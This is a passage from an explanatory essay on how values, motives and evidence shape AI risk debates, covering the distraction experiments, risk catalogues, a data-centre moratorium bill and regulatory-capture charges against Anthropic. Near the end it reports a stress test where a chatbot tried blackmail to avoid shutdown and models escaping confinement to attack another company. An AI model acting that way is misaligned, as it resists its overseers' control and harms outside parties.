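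Judicial review can work in this way. Anthropic received the documents behind the March designation only after it sued, and the government retreated from its claim about backdoors once it had to defend it. But judges decide whether an official acted lawfully, not whether the danger is real. The Washington court asked whether the department's fear was reasonable and deferred to the department on national security, so its ruling is weaker evidence about the danger than headline readers might think. Courts are also slow. The June export order lasted less than three weeks, while the supply chain case was unresolved after eight months.

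Independent evaluation is usually better for claims about what a model can do. Evaluators with security clearance could test whether Mythos helps attackers as much as officials fear, then publish the conclusion without the method. An auditor could examine the American companies' records of suspected distillation and report whether the six Chinese companies were responsible, without revealing the detection methods. The evaluators shouldn't work for anyone who would gain control or sales from the answer, which is a reason for caution about tests by both the Commerce Department and the companies.

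Written reasons and time limits are useful when officials have to act before anyone can check their claims. The law behind the California case requires the Secretary to state in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and to explain the risk to congressional committees. Hegseth made the statement, but Lin found nothing in the record about which other measures the department had considered. If a restriction expired after sixty days unless officials showed new evidence to a judge or an independent evaluator, they could respond to an emergency without keeping the power indefinitely.

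Evaluators can't determine by measurement who should decide how the military uses AI. Anthropic argued that existing law wasn't written with AI surveillance in mind, and the department argued that a supplier shouldn't add restrictions to the law. Congress could address both arguments by deciding which kinds of surveillance and autonomous weapons to allow. Those rules would apply to every supplier and would settle the question without anyone having to call Anthropic a saboteur.

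## How does mixing values into risk claims affect the case for AI safety?

Mixing values into risk claims has given AI safety more topics and more possible allies. It has also made the field's central warning, that people could lose control of advanced AI, harder to judge on its own. In experiments, reading about catastrophe did not consistently make people less worried about the harms AI already causes, as critics had feared it would.

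### The quarrel over the pause letter

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale dangers from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. Some of the most heartfelt criticism came from AI ethics researchers, who also wanted to restrain the industry. They said the letter focused on speculative dangers and neglected harms that AI companies were already causing. That June, an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

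*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects the complaints that people in AI ethics and AI safety make about each other. It withholds some sources to protect individuals, so readers can't check every charge. Critics from AI ethics said that safety researchers were mostly highly educated, well-off white men, who worried about extinction because it was one of the few harms from AI likely to reach them. They also said that talk of extinction served AI companies by making their products sound powerful, attracting staff and investors, and diverting regulators from copyright and surveillance. Safety researchers answered that the critics used insults instead of arguments, and that working only on present harms might be like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

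Safety and ethics researchers disagree partly about how likely a hazard is. According to Bristow and colleagues, safety researchers generally think developers will eventually be able to build AI agents that nobody can control, while ethics researchers think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. But the two groups also have different values. Safety researchers mostly aim to protect as many people as possible, including those not yet born, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already worst off. Suppose a foundation can fund either a way to detect deception in future models or an audit of software that wrongly denies benefits to disabled people. Two researchers who agreed on every forecast could still disagree about which to fund. Calling one danger "real" and the other "speculative" hides that disagreement by making the choice sound like a question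 of evidence alone.

The two camps also overlap. Both distrust technology companies, blame competition between them for careless releases, and support many of the same regulations. Many people combine views from both sides. Bristow and colleagues recommend testing the disputed claims where possible. One of the critics' main charges, that stories about catastrophe distract people from present harms, can be tested.

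### Do stories about catastrophe distract people?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments from the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ only in topic.

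As expected, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the 0.12 increase was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. If people had only a fixed amount of worry, their ratings for present harms should have fallen.

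The second experiment produced the one result that supports the critics. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which fell just short of significance after correction. They also rated those harms as more likely, though that result was weaker still. In the third and largest experiment, the impact rating was 0.11 points higher, too small a difference to distinguish from no change. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction. People in the third experiment also thought AI much more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe, so the doomsday headlines had not come to dominate their view of AI.

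An experiment with five headlines can't show what years of news coverage would do. Participants can also rate every danger higher, while a regulator with ten inspectors has to choose where to send them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, therefore treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question.

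The evidence about institutions is thinner. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the charge of distraction "largely unsupported", because attention to present harms has held steady or grown while people have been discussing extinction. That doesn't rule out distraction, since attention to present harms might otherwise have grown faster. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with safety researchers, argues that concern about one AI problem usually increases concern about others. The first experiment fits this claim, but the third gives it little support.

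### One list for everything

In the mid-2000s, "AI safety" mostly meant keeping a hypothetical superintelligence beneficial to humanity. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) describes how some researchers came to use the term for a wide range of harms. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered job losses, market concentration, environmental damage, privacy and copyright as well as weapons and loss of control. The 2026 edition narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. It dropped bias, the environment, privacy and copyright, leaving them to other bodies such as a United Nations panel. It still covered effects on jobs and human autonomy, in the same chapter as loss of control.

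The best-known catalogue of AI risks, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), is broader. It gathers 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists and frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts them into 24 types, including AI pursuing its own goals against people's wishes, environmental harm, worse jobs, and the "economic and cultural devaluation of human effort", which could cover both an illustrator's lost commissions and her belief that a picture needs a human maker.

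Such lists can help regulators and companies coordinate, which Slattery and colleagues point out is hard when people use the same word for different problems and different words for the same one. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) go further and argue that all research aimed at reducing harm from AI should count as AI safety, including research on bias and on companies' use of artists' work without consent. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in its training data, so researchers on one problem may help with the other. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also fear that a narrow definition lets companies profess concern about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. They want funders to compare projects by how much harm each would prevent, whatever its label.

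Comparing different kinds of harm requires a common scale, and choosing one is a value judgement. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) rated 24 types of risk in a study with 272 experts in late 2025. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy. These thresholds treat one death as equivalent to $100,000, roughly a hundredth of the value American regulators commonly use. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent.

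Assuming that governments and companies took practical precautions, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 12% for environmental harm, 11% for inequality and unemployment, and 9% for AI pursuing its own goals. These figures don't establish that data centres' emissions are a greater threat to human life than rogue AI, because $100 billion of damage is much easier to reach than a million deaths, and the experts may have had different harms in mind. Each expert also rated only the risks they knew about, so the three figures come from different groups.

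A broad list of risks can also assign a problem to the wrong people. The experts gave governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI the most responsibility for nearly all 24 risks, and gave the people affected much less. One expert explained that affected people have neither the agency nor the leverage to reduce the risks. This makes sense for a hidden flaw in a model, which no user could repair, but less sense for pay and consent, since Hollywood's writers and actors had enough leverage to win contracts covering them. If a company treats illustrators' lost work as a safety problem, its engineers may measure the loss, set an acceptable limit without the illustrators' agreement, and report that the company has met it.

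Harding and Kirk-Giannini partly accept this. They write that questions about power and legitimacy are "not naturally posed in the language of harm reduction", and they leave much of the work on those questions outside AI safety. But the catalogue lists concentration of power as one of its 24 risks. Researchers can measure how much of the market three companies control, but people still have to decide whether those companies should control that much.

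### A national moratorium

Politicians have combined the same concerns in legislation. According to *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters*, an article on Sanders's Senate website, more than 200 groups led by the environmental organisation Food and Water Watch asked Congress in December 2025 for a national moratorium on data centres, citing electricity bills among other concerns. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to impose such a moratorium.

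*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Bernie Sanders's Senate office, 2026) says the moratorium would last until national safeguards ensure that AI is safe, that workers share in its economic gains, and that it doesn't raise utility prices, harm communities or destroy the environment. The announcement cites the 2023 pause letter and warns of a race to build "an AI that destroys the planet". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that the bill is an attempt to link data centres, the most visible form of AI in many communities, with the technology itself.

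The first condition in the Senate announcement mentions "the future of humanity". Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June with nine cosponsors. Her House office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) replaced that phrase with "long-term economic and social stability". She still spoke of AI's "existential harm", so the change may mean little. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, an Associated Press report, described the bill as unlikely to advance in either chamber.

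A bill like this lets people with different objections support each other. If a company offers to pay for its own power lines, residents worried about electricity bills can't take the offer and leave the others without allies, because the moratorium would continue until all three conditions were met. But requiring all three also makes it hard to say what evidence should end the moratorium. Even if engineers proved that a data centre added nothing to anyone's electricity bill, the ban would stay until Congress had settled how to divide the gains from AI.

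The Sanders bill is better designed to protect against a catastrophe than a county moratorium. Masley, who fears advanced AI, thinks that anything short of a national moratorium with strong export controls would hardly slow AI. He cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban in a single state would delay progress by five to ten hours, even if companies did not build elsewhere instead. The bill includes both of Masley's measures, a national moratorium and a ban on exporting AI computing hardware to countries without similar safeguards. However, it would still let companies train models in the data centres they already have.

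### Borrowing a popular argument

Safety advocates have an incentive to join such campaigns. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. *How much water will AI use and does it matter*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, considers it highly unlikely that data centres will dry up the Earth within a decade, but calls the story a successful rallying cry. An advocate who feared extinction but talked about water would be substituting one hazard claim for another, and a listener who checked the water figures would learn nothing about the danger that worried the advocate.

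People often ask Masley why he doesn't go along with the false claims about water for the sake of AI safety. He answers in part that the claims may make people less receptive to his own warning, because someone who has learned to think of AI as a useless waste of water will find it hard to believe that AI could become powerful enough to be dangerous. He also thinks limits on construction would mainly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users, while companies continued to train the models he fears. The public would then see less of what the models could do.

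Masley also worries that voters may come to see a moratorium as the toughest position on AI. Politicians who back one would then get credit for acting, and demand for laws about the models themselves would fall. He describes all of this as speculative.

This last argument, that data centres distract people from catastrophe, has the same form as the critics' complaint about the pause letter and needs the same kind of evidence. Anger about data centres might instead make voters want more regulation of every kind, as the LessWrong post would predict. Masley could still be right about legislators, who can pass only a limited number of bills in a session. Researchers could check whether state legislators who voted for moratoria later became more or less likely to support rules for AI models.

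Masley also has an objection that doesn't depend on any forecast. He wants the AI safety movement not to deceive people about simple statistics to make them worry. An alliance doesn't require deception. A safety advocate can support the Sanders bill, say that her reason is the danger of losing control of AI, and still correct a false water figure when an ally repeats it.

### Does a bad argument damage the good ones?

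No experiment seems to have tested whether exposing a weak argument about AI makes people doubt a movement's stronger ones. But there is good reason to expect some damage, because most people can't check a forecast about superintelligence and have to judge the person making it, partly by claims they can check.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener is 80% sure a campaign group is careful with facts. She assumes a careful group will get a published figure badly wrong one time in twenty, and a careless group one time in four. If she then learns that the group's water figure is badly wrong, she should lower her confidence that it is careful to about 44%, and she should also trust its warning about loss of control less. If a different group made that warning, the error gives her much less reason to doubt it. Alliances between groups and long lists of risks make it harder for her to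 remember which group made which claim.

The opposition to data centres doesn't settle the matter. It grew in 2026 even though corrections of the best-known false water figure were already public, but many opponents may never have heard about the error or may have had other complaints. The people the error discouraged may also be the ones safety advocates most need to convince, such as engineers and legislative staff who check figures as part of their job.

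To isolate the effect, researchers could show participants one warning about AI's water use and another about loss of control, then tell half of them that the water figure was wrong. Both warnings would come from the same group for some participants and from different groups for the rest. If the correction reduced concern about loss of control even when the groups were different, safety advocates would have reason to worry about their allies' mistakes as well as their own.

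### How much risk is too much?

Warnings about losing control of AI also depend on values, even when they don't include complaints about water or jobs. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) quotes an international standard that defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", and points out that society has not agreed on how much risk from AI to tolerate. A person who calls a model unsafe is therefore both estimating its risk and judging that risk intolerable.

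Saeri and colleagues write that a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable under many risk management frameworks. Few people would disagree if the catastrophe were a million deaths. But if it were a loss of $100 billion, which is less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, some would accept the risk in return for better medicine.

It also matters whether the people who take a risk are the ones who bear it. A mountaineer may accept a 1% chance of dying, but a bus company isn't entitled to accept that risk for its passengers. The experts in the study thought that AI users and the public were the most exposed, while developers and governments were the most responsible for prevention. Suppose a precaution would cost a developer $1 billion and prevent an accident that would do $100 billion of damage, of which the developer would have to pay $5 billion.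 The developer's action threshold is then a 20% chance of an accident, while society's is 1%. If everyone agrees that the chance is 10%, the developer has no financial reason to take the precaution, even though it would be worthwhile for society.

Making the developer liable for all the damage would bring the two thresholds together, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks no company may risk other people's lives without their consent. Advocates of restrictions face a similar objection, because a pause could delay treatment for patients who didn't agree to wait.

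The largest differences come from how much weight people give to future generations. Suppose a restriction would prevent human extinction but would do as much harm as 80 million deaths, through delayed medicines and lost growth. Suppose also that, if humanity survived, another 792 billion people would live after the eight billion alive today.

| How much each future person counts | Loss from extinction, in present lives | Action threshold |
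|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 8 billion | 1% |
| A hundredth as much as a living person | 15.9 billion | 0.5% |
| As much as a living person | 800 billion | 0.01% |

In the 2023 forecasting project, the median sceptic's final estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 0.12%, and the median worried participant's was 20%. If these figures referred to extinction alone, 20% would be above every threshold in the table, and 0.12% would be below the first two but twelve times the third. A sceptic who gave future people full weight should therefore support this restriction without changing her forecast.

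Someone who accepted the 20% estimate could also reasonably oppose the restriction. If he thought it would remove only a fiftieth of the danger, he would expect it to lower the chance of extinction by 0.4 percentage points, which is not enough to justify the restriction if he counts only people now alive.

The table leaves out harm that the restriction itself might do to later generations. If a pause became permanent and humanity never got the benefits of advanced AI, that harm would also grow with the number of future people, and the threshold might not fall much. Some philosophers also deny that people who never come to exist have lost anything. Safety advocates who expect a 20% chance of disaster can avoid these questions, because the danger to people now alive is enough for their argument. Advocates who think the chance is closer to 0.1% usually have to defend giving so much weight to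 people who haven't been born.

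## Does exposing the motive behind a hazard claim refute it?

Exposing the motive behind a hazard claim doesn't refute it. Knowing why someone gives a warning helps a listener decide how far to trust her word, but her reasons don't affect whether the hazard exists. Accelerationists often answer warnings about AI with a motive argument, which attacks why someone makes a claim and leaves open whether the claim is true. But their best argument is that, even if the danger is real, large companies will shape any new rules to suit themselves, so the public will get less competition and hardly any more safety.

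### Baptists and bootleggers

This case rests on an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who began reviewing proposed regulations for the US government in 1976. In his 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle recalls that he had expected to teach regulators some economics. But many of them already knew plenty, and some industry representatives feared he would get rid of the costly rules their companies had to follow.

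Yandle explained this with the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, wanted them too, because on Sundays they had no legal competitors. Similarly, a company may want a regulation that protects it from competitors or new technology, and it is most likely to get one that also addresses a public worry.

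The theory explains why a rule passes and what form it takes, but it doesn't imply that the Baptists are wrong about drink. Yandle later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by another regulatory economist, extends it to deregulation and calls the phenomenon universal. For example, a company that would profit from the repeal of a safety rule can let sincere believers in liberty argue for the repeal.

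In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen (2023) applied the theory to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI may destroy humanity or society. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI companies and kept out start-ups and open-source developers. Andreessen argues that the bootleggers usually win. He cites the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act instead, and the same banks are now much larger.

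Fortune (2023) agreed that the same firms still dominated Wall Street but noted that the next banking crisis had exposed weaknesses in regional banks instead. A bank can also grow and still become less likely to fail, so to show that the reformers got nothing, Andreessen would need evidence about the banks' safety as well as their size.

Andreessen accepts that it isn't enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and he gives other arguments. But he also writes that AI safety experts and AI ethicists are "paid to be doomers" and that concern about AI risk has become a cult. If pay is a reason to discount what people say, it applies to him too, since his investment fund backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least ten more in 2023, according to TIME.

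### The charge against Anthropic

The most prominent recent motive argument is about Anthropic. In October 2025 its co-founder and head of policy, Jack Clark, wrote in an essay that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

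The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Neither man could prove anything about Anthropic's intentions this way. A better question was whether state laws were hurting start-ups, because someone could count the start-ups that had to comply and add up their costs.

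In August 2026, on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker accused Anthropic of wanting to decide, together with the government, who could use the most powerful AI. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company tried to design rules that would slow the leading developers and help smaller ones. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. Anthropic also wanted the government to test the most capable models more rigorously than the rest. Amodei added that AI tends to concentrate power even without regulation, because the best models need so much computing power. Sacks then warned against creating "a DMV for AI", a regulatory agency he named after the offices that issue American driving licences. He said it would make developers queue for approval and hold the United States back against China.

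In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) sided with Amodei on regulation. He observed that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules, though he conceded that big chains probably find it easier to comply.

The exemption matters because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose a set of rules costs every company $5 million a year. Anthropic's annual revenue was running at about $65 billion that August, so it would pay less than 0.01% of its revenue, while a start-up with revenue of $100 million would pay 5%. Without an exemption, the rules would give Anthropic an advantage even if nobody there wanted one. If the rules exempt companies with revenue below $500 million, the start-up pays nothing and no covered company pays more than 1%.

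In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law that would include risk assessments, outside audits and limits on using AI to improve AI. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). But he also made an argument that didn't depend on anyone's motives. He thought a proposed threshold would burden smaller developers, who are less able to absorb the cost, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). The threshold would cover models whose training took at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about a hundredth of what the leading models use.

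Anyone can check that argument by listing the developers above the threshold but behind the leaders and estimating what each would pay. If Sacks is right, legislators can raise the threshold and keep the law. Amodei's reasoning in August implies that Anthropic should welcome that change. If Anthropic lobbied against it, that would be better evidence of capture than anything in Clark's essay.

### Does Anthropic behave as if it means it?

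Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks told the AI companies in September to slow down and stop asking for anything in return. He preferred product liability, which makes companies pay for harm after it happens, to a system of approvals. His call to slow down resembles the remedy test, because a company that fears its own technology can act without waiting for a law.

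Anthropic has since done some of what Sacks asked. According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it is delaying part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks. But Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic has accepted a much shorter wait than it proposes for everyone. Its shares rose about 8% on the news. Investors may have expected rules that would protect a leading company, or may just have been relieved that the plan would cost so little.

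A sincere company and a scheming one would both ask for a law. A company that slows down alone may lose customers to a less careful rival, and the danger would remain. A company that is ahead might also like a rule that makes everyone wait, because its rivals would find it harder to overtake. However, Anthropic has some reason to fear government power over AI, because officials used export controls against two of its models in June.

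Leading companies called for limits again in December. VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) took this as an admission that the companies don't trust themselves to control what they are making. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quoted them and suggested that the companies might just want to keep out competitors, which also fits the companies' statements.

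Some critics who want strict regulation also distrust the AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting him and his industry set the pace. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants regulation that Anthropic and OpenAI don't design. Their objection is about control, and would stand even if Amodei were sincere and right about every hazard. Calling it "regulatory capture" makes it easy to confuse with doubt about the hazards.

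### How much is an interested warning worth?

A motive matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. If an AI company says that an unreleased model is dangerous and gives no details, its motive is among the few things outsiders can consider. If it publishes a repeatable test, they can run it themselves. Motive still matters a little, because someone with a stake in the claim may publish the alarming test and leave out three reassuring ones. Outsiders can address this by looking for the missing tests.

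The value of a warning depends on how much likelier the speaker is to give it when the danger is real. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 new technologies are dangerous in some particular way. Before anyone speaks, the chance that a given technology is dangerous is 10%. The table shows how much three kinds of speaker should change that estimate. (The figures are invented.)

| Speaker | Warns if the danger is real | Warns if it isn't | Chance of danger after a warning |
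|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about everything | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Gains from warning but responds to evidence | 60% | 20% | 25% |
| Loses money by warning | 30% | 1% | 77% |

The first speaker warns about all 1,000 technologies, so a warning from her carries no information. The chance of danger stays at 10%, and a listener who thinks "she would say that anyway, so it must be safe" is mistaken.

The second speaker warns about 60 of the 100 dangerous technologies and 180 of the 900 safe ones. Only 60 of her 240 warnings are right, but each one should still raise a listener's estimate of the chance that the technology is dangerous from 10% to 25%. If he supports restricting a technology when that chance is above 15%, her warning should move him from opposing a restriction to supporting it.

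It isn't obvious which row describes Anthropic. Sacks thinks the company profits from its warnings. Yet Kahn reports that Baker, the investor on Sacks's podcast, complained that Amodei's warnings were turning the public against AI and making business harder for AI companies. Both could be true if the warnings hurt the industry but helped Anthropic against its rivals. But the more a warning hurts the company that gives it, the closer that company is to the third row.

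Opposing statements do not necessarily cancel out when both sides have an interest, although people often assume that they do and can therefore be ignored. Suppose an investor calls 95% of the safe technologies safe, but also 80% of the dangerous ones. If the second speaker warns about a technology and the investor says it is safe, the chance of danger falls only from 25% to 22%, because he is almost as likely to call a dangerous technology safe as a safe one. To cancel her warning completely, he would have to be three times as likely to call a technology safe when it was safe as when it was dangerous.

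This calculation assumes that the two speakers judge independently, which is often untrue. In September 2026 the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. If each were like the second speaker and had judged independently, their four warnings would raise the chance of danger from 10% to 90%. If three had only followed the first, the warnings would raise it only to 25%. The right figure is probably in between, because the other three were responding to Amodei's essay but had also seen what their own models could do.

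### Incumbents who warned about new technology

The accelerationists' historical case is fairly strong. In *Innovation and Its Enemies* (2016), the Kenyan scholar Calestous Juma describes six centuries of resistance to new technologies, from coffee to genetically modified crops. Established businesses often led the resistance. When margarine threatened butter in the United States, dairy interests spread claims that it was unhealthy. Congress taxed margarine in 1886, and some states required sellers to dye it pink, although the dye had no health benefit.

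Juma argues that people resist a technology mainly because they expect to lose income, status or a way of life while others gain. That explains why a hazard claim may persist after someone has answered it, but it doesn't show that the claim was false. Even margarine later turned out to have a real hazard, though not one the dairy farmers had identified. For much of the twentieth century, many brands contained trans fats, which cause heart disease.

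A history of mistaken warnings can also mislead by leaving out the ones that proved correct. Andreessen cites the Pessimists Archive, a collection of old panics about new technology. In notes on Andreessen's essay, the writer Alan Jacobs asks whether anyone has ever correctly predicted that a technology would do harm and, if so, where those people appear in the archive.

The critics of leaded petrol would belong there. In the early 1920s, General Motors researchers found that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking. In October 1924, five workers died after making it at a Standard Oil refinery in New Jersey, and others hallucinated. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that exhaust fumes would slowly poison the public as well. Its defenders dismissed such warnings as hysteria, and one executive called the additive a "gift of God". A government committee found no good grounds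 for a ban but recommended more research. Industry-funded scientists did most of that research for the next four decades.

The companies' motive was a good reason to distrust their reassurances, but it couldn't show that the exhaust was harmful, as measurements did. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had found lead contamination while calculating the age of the Earth, argued that Americans carried far more lead in their bodies than was natural. Later studies linked lead to lower intelligence in children. The United States began phasing out leaded petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

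Thomas Edison's warnings against alternating current are a better test, because he was plainly protecting his business. Edison sold direct current, and George Westinghouse was winning customers with alternating current. In 1888 the engineer Harold Brown, helped by Edison's laboratory, killed dogs with alternating current in public demonstrations. Edison's side also encouraged New York to use it for the electric chair.

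Edison's business interests were a better reason to doubt his proposed remedy for the dangers of high-voltage alternating current than to doubt his warning about them. The current did kill people. In October 1889, a lineman named John Feeks died in the wires above a Manhattan street. Those wires were just as dangerous to someone who dismissed the warning because of Edison's interests. Edison was mistaken about the remedy, though. He wanted to keep the current out of cities, but insulation, earthing and safer wiring reduced the danger enough for most of the world to adopt it.

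### How often are alarms false?

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner (2013) reviewed 88 cases for the European Environment Agency, all of which critics of regulation had described as false alarms. They concluded that only four involved regulators acting against a danger that didn't exist: swine flu in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In most of the others, the danger was real, scientists were still unsure, or regulators had never acted. The four errors still mattered. The swine flu programme vaccinated over 40 million Americans against an epidemic that never came, and some of them developed a rare paralysing illness.

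Hansen and Tickner began with alleged false alarms, so their 5% is the share of those allegations that held up, not the share of all warnings that were false. Critics of precaution can also object that the four false alarms they counted don't include alarms that frightened the public for years but never led to a regulation, or alarms that remain uncertain. A restriction can also do more harm than good when the danger is real but small, which is the mistake accelerationists worry about most. The review is still a good reason to check any list of past panics before using it to dismiss a new warning.

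### Doubting the danger because of the remedy

People may also doubt a danger because they dislike what someone proposes to do about it. Psychologists call this solution aversion. In a 2014 paper with that title, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay asked Americans to read a statement that the world would warm by 3.2 degrees this century, together with a possible remedy. When the remedy was government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much. When the remedy relied on the free market, such as green technology, 55% did. Democrats' answers showed no such difference.

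The pattern isn't limited to conservatives. In another experiment, people who favoured strict gun control thought violent burglaries were less common when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. The samples were small, with 120 to 188 people per experiment, and some participants may have used a factual question to express opposition to a policy. But the result fits the geoengineering experiment by Kahan and colleagues, in which the proposed remedy affected how people judged a climate study.

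The same worry can apply to AI even without a study of AI. Someone who hates the idea of a federal licensing agency may find it easier to believe that AI is safe, and someone who wants to restrain technology companies may find it easier to believe that it isn't. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same warning about losing control of AI, then telling half of them that the remedy is a licensing agency and the other half that it is the product liability Sacks prefers. If accelerationists in the second group took the danger more seriously than those in the first, dislike of the agency would explain some of their doubt.

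In his essay, Andreessen objects to a remedy instead of arguing about the hazard. He describes "AI alignment" as an extension of the battles over what people may say on social media, and tells readers not to let "the thought police suppress AI". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied that this merges two subjects. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend, while content moderation means deciding what a chatbot may say. Someone can want a chatbot to discuss any opinion but not to copy itself onto other people's computers. Removing every rule about offensive speech would not make developers better at controlling their models.

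Some safety researchers put hate speech and loss of control in the same category, so the confusion isn't entirely Andreessen's fault. But the confusion lets him answer an engineering question with a good argument against censorship.

### Which claims of low risk are about something else?

Some accelerationist claims that sound like estimates of risk mostly concern liberty or growth. According to UnHerd (2024), Andreessen said that political control of AI would be "a thousand times more dangerous" than political control of social media. His claim combines a forecast that AI will run schools, health care and government with a value judgment that officials shouldn't decide what such systems may say. Both may be right, but neither makes a loss of control less likely. When Sacks says that AI is "too powerful to centralize", he is talking about who should have it, and he assumes that it is powerful.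 When Andreessen calls developing AI "a moral obligation", he is saying how much its benefits matter, which raises his action threshold but doesn't change the probability of disaster.

The removal test also applies to an accelerationist who says the danger is negligible. He could say whether he would accept a licensing agency if he thought the chance of catastrophe was 10%. If he wouldn't, his low estimate isn't the reason for his position. He may have a good argument that such an agency would be useless or tyrannical, and he could make it without mentioning the odds.

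Others argue about the hazard directly. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason that a stress test in which a chatbot tried blackmail to avoid being shut down was "very contrived", and that people can simply turn an AI system off. He also acknowledged that AI poses a real danger in cyberattacks. Kahn reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from the closed setting where researchers had confined them and attacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Nobody had staged this to make a point, which weakens Mittelsteadt's case. But OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks, which supports his case because its staff could evidently still stop the work.

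Andreessen has also made direct arguments. He concedes that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. On jobs, he argues that automation lowers prices, leaving people with money to spend on other things, which creates new work. Even Jacobs, who dislikes most of the essay, credits this part with addressing the question. More recently, Andreessen argued that both utopians and doomers expect change too quickly, because eight billion people won't adopt AI all at once, according to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026). That is a reasonable forecast about the economy, but it is less reassuring about a laboratory accident, which could happen before the public adopts anything.

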